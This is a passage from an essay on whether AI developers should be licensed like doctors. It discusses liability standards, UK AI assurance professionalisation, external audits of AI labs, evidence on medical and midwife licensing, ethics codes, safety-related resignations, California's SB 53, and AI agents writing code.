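In Choi's view, AI development partly meets the first condition. Developers choose learning methods and settings largely by trial and error, but much of their other work is routine or rests on established mathematics. It meets the second because a model only approximates the world and will sometimes be wrong. But in 2024 he did not think society needed AI the way it needs doctors. He compared AI to aviation in the early twentieth century, when flying was dangerous and few people depended on it. American law at the time imposed strict liability for crashes, and Choi favoured the same for AI for now.

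The professional standard can be lenient, because a jury may not ask whether accepted practice was good enough. In her Jotwell review of Choi's article, Rebecca Crootof shows how this leniency might help OpenAI, which in March 2023 published a list of harms its model could cause and its attempts to prevent them. A jury could find those attempts inadequate under the ordinary standard, but under a professional standard OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had done more than most similar companies. Crootof also prefers strict liability in the near term, though she points out that Choi's test depends on vague words such as "essential".

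Sharma sees the professional standard as a benefit because it would protect careful developers from juries that judge with hindsight. She also expects the board's rules to become part of accepted practice, which could raise the standard above what companies do now. That is a good reply if the board is independent. As a further check, judges could reject illogical expert opinion, as English courts have done since *Bolitho*.

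Choi's position is not entirely fixed. Later the same year, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he argued that liability should normally depend on fault, and called the professional standard "arguably" a better fit while practices are changing quickly. He observed that strict liability works best when the company knows how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, and that otherwise it merely penalises the company. As hospitals and offices come to depend on AI, the three conditions in his earlier article will increasingly favour the professional standard.

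These disagreements are about compensation, so they don't rule out licensing. Choi accepts that licensing effectively screens out unqualified people. A law could make the company pay for harm without proof of carelessness, so victims' compensation would not depend on the industry's customs. A disciplinary body could separately decide whether the developer should keep working.

### Regulating the company instead

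If the company has to pay anyway, the law may not need to hold individual developers accountable too. Managers decide what to build, how long to test it and when to release it, which is one reason to prefer the organisational ethics that Mittelstadt also recommended. If Ana and Ben's company expected a large enough fine for selling discriminatory software, its managers would have no reason to order it.

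Strümke and colleagues reply that companies have a social dilemma too, since a company that spends more on ethics may lose business to rivals. They would solve this through developers, because if no developer will build a harmful system, no company can gain an advantage by selling one. They also expect companies to look for loopholes in any rules that apply to them.

This is not a convincing reason to prefer licences. A rule that binds every company would remove the careful company's disadvantage, just as a rule that binds every developer removes Ana's. A professional code will also have loopholes. Strümke and colleagues themselves consider legislation necessary, but not enough. A better argument for giving developers duties of their own is that they know more than regulators. Ana knows that the hiring tool discriminates long before anyone outside the company could find out. Companies can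 also outsource work, and Choi warns that they might try to escape liability by classifying the people who prepare their data as independent contractors.

### Professionalizing AI assurance

The British government has started with the people who work in AI assurance, which means checking and vouching for AI systems, including auditing them. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), some 524 companies offered AI assurance in the United Kingdom and employed about 12,500 people, but customers could not easily tell which companies were good. Certificates existed, but no nationally accredited body issued them.

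The department considered certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It preferred to begin with individuals. Experts still disagree about how to test AI, so certifying a method might imply a consensus that does not exist, and the firms' services vary too much for one set of requirements. Even for individuals, the department thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body straight away. The government chose to move slowly even with assurance because it thought the field was too young, an argument Sharma rejects for developers.

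In June 2026 the department convened a consortium to lay the foundations of an AI assurance profession. BCS, the United Kingdom's chartered institute for IT, leads it, and the members include the national standards and accreditation bodies and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* says the consortium has an initial term of one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* says it plans to produce a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements for the information that auditors need. The consortium will also recommend a route to formal recognition. The trade association techUK leads its industry advisory group, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says companies that build, buy and deploy AI will have a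 voice, which means that companies under inspection will help to shape the inspectors' profession.

Because the register would be voluntary, a company that dislikes a registered auditor's findings could hire an unregistered auditor instead. A code of ethics will not make a company hand over its training data either. The department found that auditors often struggle to get such information, partly because companies want to keep it confidential.

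BCS wants to go further and require AI practitioners themselves to register. The Engineering Council reports that in a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults, 82 per cent thought that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. BCS members seem to want something similar. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, told a conference in September 2026 that four in five members would like recognised ethical training or certification. BCS would gain members and influence from compulsory registration, as one would expect from Larson's account of professions. The public might be less enthusiastic if registration made services more expensive.

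In the United States, external auditing of AI companies is starting before a profession of AI auditors exists. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement an accord the companies signed with the White House in September. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

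These auditors may face much the same dilemma as Ana, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a more lenient one. Licences did not solve this problem in accounting. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company, and in 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. AI auditors are not licensed, and no such board inspects them.

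## What the evidence shows about licences, codes and refusing an employer

Sharma wants to give AI developers a version of medicine's system, so it matters whether that system protects patients. It could protect them by removing dangerous doctors or by helping other doctors do better work. Researchers have mostly studied these effects separately.

### How often doctors lose their licences

In 2025, tribunals struck off 48 of the United Kingdom's 410,566 registered doctors, or about one in 8,500, and suspended another 68, according to the General Medical Council's *GMC publishes fitness to practise data for doctors*. The regulator assessed 13,465 concerns that year and closed 12,146 of them without a full investigation. The General Medical Council's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026) gives the figures for earlier years:

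| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered doctors | 350,976 | 378,054 | 410,566 |
| Concerns assessed | 9,074 | 10,031 | 13,465 |
| Investigations opened | 1,007 | 814 | 997 |
| Tribunal cases concluded | 269 | 250 | 160 |
| Doctors suspended | 91 | 109 | 68 |
| Doctors struck off | 58 | 60 | 48 |

Complaints rose by almost half in four years while tribunal cases fell by two-fifths. The regulator says it has become better at screening complaints early, but greater leniency could also explain these figures.

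More than nine in ten of the 2025 tribunal cases involved misconduct, criminal convictions or both. Misconduct can include very poor medical care, but the regulator's examples are dishonesty and sexual misconduct. A similar body for AI developers might therefore be good at removing someone who faked test results but much less useful against someone who chose a poor threshold for flagging cancer.

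A regulator of AI developers would receive fewer useful complaints than a medical regulator does. Members of the public raised 80 per cent of the concerns about doctors, while employers raised only 190. A patient usually knows who treated her, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring program does not know who trained it, so most reports about AI developers would have to come from colleagues.

Regulators are easier to judge in the United States because each state has its own medical board, which can be compared with the others. Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* counts actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revoking or restricting a licence. Ohio's board took 1.82 of these a year for every 1,000 doctors, and the board in neighbouring Indiana took 0.17. Pennsylvania's main board took 30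 in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. Most of the difference between Ohio and Indiana probably comes from the boards, since the quality of doctors surely doesn't vary elevenfold between the two states. Oshel and Steinbrook work with Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants tougher discipline, but their data come from a federal database that boards must report to.

Their comparison cannot show what the right rate would be. Nationwide, boards took 1,196 serious disciplinary actions in 2023, down from 1,489 in 2017, and the pandemic may explain some of the fall. A federal study estimated that older and disabled Americans on Medicare suffered 59,000 preventable injuries in hospital in one month of 2008. Most such errors would not justify ending a career, but the gap suggests that discipline does little about ordinary mistakes.

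Medical boards can be lenient even when the evidence is strong. The law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth found that Tennessee's board let two-thirds of doctors facing evidence of sexual misconduct keep practising, according to the Cato Institute's review of her book *The Licensing Racket*. Most board members are practitioners, and she describes them as "primed to see the humanity in their fallen colleagues", according to a Vanderbilt Law School summary.

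Britain's reforms have not entirely solved this problem. Bawden (2025), in *Doctors guilty of sexual abuse not being struck off, study finds*, reports on an analysis by the Royal College of Surgeons. In nearly a quarter of cases where tribunals found a doctor guilty of sexual misconduct, they suspended the doctor although the General Medical Council had asked them to strike the doctor off. The tribunal service issued new guidance on sexual misconduct cases in September 2025. The Professional Standards Authority, which checks the regulator, found in its *General Medical Council Performance Review* for 2024/25 that the council met all five standards on fitness to practise. Those standards mostly concern how the council runs its process, so it can meet them even if some penalties are too light.

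### Whether licensing improves the work

The best evidence that licensing can save lives comes from midwifery. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 American states began requiring midwives to hold a licence. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared how deaths from pregnancy and childbirth changed in those states and in states whose laws stayed the same, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent. Early in the period, about 700 women died for every 100,000 live births, so this would mean roughly fifty fewer deaths per 100,000 births.

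Anderson and colleagues found no sign that deaths from tetanus, or from sepsis unrelated to childbirth, fell in states that licensed midwives. Those deaths should also have fallen if these states were just learning about hygiene faster than the others. They also did not find that the laws coincided with a move to hospital births. Data from cities gave a similar but less certain estimate of 6.7 per cent.

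The new requirements for midwives were often modest. California required a diploma and an examination, while Mississippi judged applicants on qualities such as their character and cleanliness. Training typically taught midwives to prevent infection, recognise complications and call a doctor in time. Most states already licensed doctors by 1900, but studies from the period found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors used forceps too often and carried infections from their other patients, a danger that the profession had been slow to recognise and that licensing did not prevent.

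*The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* (Kleiner, 2017) reviewed research on many occupations and found little evidence that licensing improves quality. It did find that licensing and related restrictions raise prices by 5 to 33 per cent. For example, rules that made nurse practitioners work under a doctor's supervision raised the price of a healthy child's check-up by 10 per cent and had no effect on child mortality. *Appendix C*, a table of studies from the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, lists a study of dentists that found no effect on dental health.

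These findings are compatible with the midwife study. Much of the health care research Kleiner cites looks at tougher rules for occupations that were already licensed, whereas the midwives had previously faced no rules. AI developers are in the position the midwives were in, so a first licence might do more good than Kleiner's review suggests.

In other ways the midwives are a poor guide to AI. A midwife usually attended a birth alone, which is partly why Anderson and colleagues chose to study midwives. In a modern hospital, so many specialists treat each patient that it is hard to isolate the effect of licensing one of them, and AI developers work in teams too. The midwives' examiners also knew that clean hands save lives. AI examiners could test for comparable basics, including the errors that spoiled the Covid-19 tools in Sharma's example, but nobody yet knows what to teach developers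 so that they can reliably make a very capable model safe.

### Codes with and without enforcement

A code of ethics costs much less than a licensing system. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios about ethical problems at work. They found no detectable difference between the answers of participants told to consider the ACM's code and those of the other participants.

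This is good evidence that a quick reminder does little. But the participants had nothing to gain or lose, and an experiment of this size could miss a small effect. The experiment also did not test Seger's idea that principles work slowly, through years of repetition among colleagues.

In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) combined more than thirty years of research on unethical choices at work, drawn from real workplaces as well as experiments. Once they allowed for other features of the organisation, having a code made no detectable difference, but people made fewer unethical choices where the organisation enforced its code. This supports Mittelstadt's doubts about principles without sanctions. It does not prove that enforcement caused the better behaviour, because an honest company may be more likely to enforce its code.

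A more recent experiment found more support for oaths. In *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*, Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they could make money by evading a tax. Ten of the 21 oaths they tested raised compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, even though no board was going to punish anyone for breaking them. However, the players swore just before choosing, and honesty cost them only a small sum. A developer who took Suskind's "Hinton Oath" might face the decision years later, with a job at stake. If oaths are useful in AI, the best place for one may be the form that approves a system's release.

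### Why developers did not want a licence

Software developers have already had a chance to become a licensed profession. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The ACM, which had been working with the IEEE Computer Society to establish software engineering as a profession, opposed licensing in 1999 and left the joint effort in 2000. It considered licensing premature because nobody knew enough about making software reliable for a licence to guarantee it, and it thought a licence would falsely reassure the public. Critics also complained that candidates would have to pass a general engineering examination on subjects few programmers had studied, such as thermodynamics.

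The IEEE Computer Society continued, and with the Texas board and two engineering associations it developed a specialist examination in software engineering. NCEES, the council that runs licensing examinations for American engineers, first offered it in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it in the first five annual sittings, and NCEES ended it after April 2019. In 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 55 for naval architecture and marine engineering and 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018).

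Tim Miller, who ran the examinations, told NSPE that it was hard to get people to take them when state boards were not regulating the field. American states generally exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so a programmer at a software company could legally skip the examination. The low number of candidates is therefore weak evidence about whether a compulsory licence would work.

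They are a more direct warning for the voluntary register of AI auditors that the British consortium is planning. Auditors will have little reason to join it unless customers or regulators insist on registration.

The episode also shows that a compulsory licence might have little support among the people who would need one. Doctors campaigned for licensing in West Virginia, but the ACM opposed it for software engineers. Legislators can still impose a licence on an occupation that has not asked for one, which is roughly what happened to the midwives after doctors and public health officials demanded it. But AI companies have much more political influence than the midwives, many of whom were Black or foreign-born and who had too little influence to resist.

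### Refusing, reporting and resigning

Sharma hopes a licence would embolden developers to refuse when their company tells them to build something too fast. In 2026, some people at the leading companies left instead. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI's risks. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

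On 8 October, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) recommended such resignations more generally in *If You Prioritize Safety, Leave Frontier AI Companies*. In the earlier example, he was asking Ana to refuse and hoping that Ben would too. If enough skilled people leave, a company may struggle to replace them. If only a few do, the main effect inside the company may be to leave behind a staff less concerned about safety. These resignations cannot show how often developers stop something from within, and companies have little reason to publicise such cases.

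Collective refusal by employees has worked at least once, though only for several years. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Other companies took on the work, and Google dropped the promise in 2025. The employees could not bind Google's competitors, a problem that Strümke and colleagues want to solve with a national licence.

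A licence does not always protect a professional who refuses an employer. Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho, objected to plans to test a diarrhoea medicine containing saccharin on patients. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but it found the Hippocratic oath too general to have forbidden the research and ruled against her. An AI developer who relied on a promise to "do no harm" could expect the same result.

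California has since given some AI developers a different kind of protection. SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies that train the largest models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law itself. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns.

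The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only if they report to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, so Ana's hiring tool would not qualify.

SB 53 also protects employees who report concerns, but not those who refuse to do the work. An older California law protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal, so Ana could rely on it if the tool broke discrimination law. Someone who thinks a new model is too dangerous to train usually cannot rely on it, because training the model is legal. If a binding standard required certain tests first, a developer could lawfully refuse to skip them. Sharma's board could write such a standard, but an ordinary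 safety regulator could also do so without licensing anyone.

### Whom a licence would bind when AI writes the code

All these proposals assume that a company needs people like Ana to build its systems, which is becoming less true. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

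*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The two companies' figures do not conflict, because they measure different things. A licence would still bind plenty of people at either company, though many of them now direct and check code they did not write.

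An AI agent has no licence to lose, which weakens Strümke and colleagues' argument that a company would gain little by replacing Ana. If she refuses to build the tool, her manager can ask an agent to do it, unless the law requires a licensed person to take responsibility for the result.

Sharma's rule on final approval has precedents. Kleiner gives the example of electrical work, where someone without a licence may do much of the wiring but a licensed electrician has to inspect it and certify that it is safe. Sharma's rule would work similarly for AI, whether a person or a program wrote the code. An electrician can inspect a house in a day, but no one can read everything a large group of agents produces. A developer who approved it all unread would repeat the Hyatt Regency engineer's mistake. The law would have to specify what the approver must check, and give them the power to delay a release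 until they had checked it.

Automation also threatens developers' main advantage over regulators, which is that they learn of problems first. If AI agents train and test the next version of Ana's hiring tool, a rejected applicant may be the first person to discover that it discriminates.
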